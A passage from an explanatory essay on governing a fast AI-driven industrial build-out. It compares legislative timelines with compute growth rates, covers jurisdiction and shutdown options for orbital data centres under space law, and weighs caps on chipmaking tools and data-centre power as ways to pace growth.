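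RAND, a US research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps growing through AI, its use in the economy and reinvestment, until followers can no longer catch up through policy changes or competition. From that point, people outside the leading country could no longer exercise oversight, even if that country's own government still had full control.

### Lawmaking at the speed of industry

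The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, about 3.3 years later. Most of its requirements began to apply after that. The table shows how much an industry would grow during this and other official delays. The six-month column uses the middle of the range that *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* gives for the best existing methods.

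| Official process | Growth if industry doubles every year | Every 6 months | Every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments on the remote-access rule (60 days) | 12% | 26% | 13-fold |
| Deadline for existing data centres to get a licence (90 days) | 19% | 41% | 49-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force (3.3 years) | 10-fold | 100-fold | reaches Earth's energy limit |
| First chip controls to remote-access rule (4.1 years) | 17-fold | 300-fold | reaches Earth's energy limit |

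At the fastest rate, 3.3 years would allow about 75 doublings, but industry would run out of land for solar panels within 19 weeks. A legislature would probably not get past holding hearings in those 19 weeks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments. They move faster in emergencies, and officials who already have the legal power to halt a project can use it within days. Converting today's industry would also take about four years, slightly longer than the AI Act took. A law proposed when the conversion began could therefore be in force before growth reached full speed, but one proposed after the first doubling would probably come too late on the fast path.

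### Authority over computers in space

Computers in orbit would still be subject to the law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space and must supervise them. A 1972 convention makes the launching country liable for damage its satellites cause. SpaceX is a US company and launches from US soil, so the United States would be responsible for its data centres. SpaceX could not easily move abroad, because US rules restrict the export of rocket technology.

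Companies might still avoid supervision the way shipowners do. Shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules and sometimes switch registration when a government starts to enforce its rules. An AI company could set up in a permissive country and rent computers in orbit, although it could do the same with computers on the ground.

A government that wanted to stop an orbital data centre would have several options:

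- It could fine the operator or prosecute its managers, who live on Earth.
- It could order ground stations to cut their links to the satellites. Users would lose access, but the satellites could keep computing, and might reach a ground station in another country.
- It could disable them. Satellites are fragile and hard to repair, and attacking them would kill nobody. But debris could make some orbits unusable.
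- It could ban further launches. With five-year lifetimes and no replacements, a network would shrink by about a fifth of its original size each year.

Capturing satellites one at a time would avoid the debris. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it to a disposal orbit. This method would be far too slow for a network of a million satellites, so a government that wanted to shut the whole network down quickly would need the operator's cooperation.

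As long as SpaceX is the only company that can launch on the necessary scale, a government could limit the growth of compute in orbit by limiting SpaceX's launches. But SpaceX's dominance also makes control easier to lose, because the company develops AI itself and rivals might depend on it to reach orbit. In its podcast on orbital data centres, Forethought raises concerns about how this would affect the concentration of power and the possibility of pausing AI. It also suggests that models might be safer from theft in orbit than on the ground, even though satellites would be easier to attack.

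The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit one another's lunar stations if they give notice and allow visits in return. No such right exists for satellites or data centres on Earth. SpaceX's planned lunar factories would need chips from Earth, so governments could halt production of AI satellites there by blocking chip shipments. They would lose that power once chips could be made on the Moon, which is a good reason to settle who controls a lunar factory before it can make all its own parts. Forethought warns that a country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

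### Slowing the build-out deliberately

Governments could try to lengthen the oversight window by capping or pacing growth. Of the things they could limit, chipmaking tools are the easiest to count. If ASML made the same number of EUV machines every year, chipmaking capacity would grow by a roughly fixed amount each year instead of by a fixed percentage. But existing chips would keep running, and the cap would take more than a year to have much effect on new ones.

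A limit on data centres' power use would work sooner, and inspectors could check it with meters and satellites. But chips keep becoming more efficient, so compute could still double about every two years under a fixed power limit.

Neither cap would stop software from improving, since in Greenblatt's model extra research labour speeds up progress even when hardware is fixed. Governments would therefore also have to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. That limit is much harder to verify, because the same chips can be used to serve customers one day and run experiments the next.

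Cheating matters less when growth is slow. Suppose that two blocs agree to grow at 0.30 per year, but one secretly grows at 0.80. After six months, its output is 28% larger than the other's. If it could grow at 16 per year, its output would be 3.7 times the other's after one month. Inspectors would surely notice, but the honest bloc would have little time to respond.

Pacing therefore looks most workable during the conversion, when restraint sacrifices little, a few companies supply the essential tools, and factories still need human workers. But it would be hard to win support for it then, because the benefits would be close and the dangers still hypothetical. Binder is probably right that competition would make a permanent cap unstable, but a temporary limit has to hold only until people understand the systems they are building.

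Governments that are not yet willing to slow compute growth could still prepare to do so. They could pass laws in advance that let officials suspend deliveries of EUV machines or cap a data centre's power, and agree with other countries on what would trigger those powers. The negotiations would take years, but officials could then act in days.
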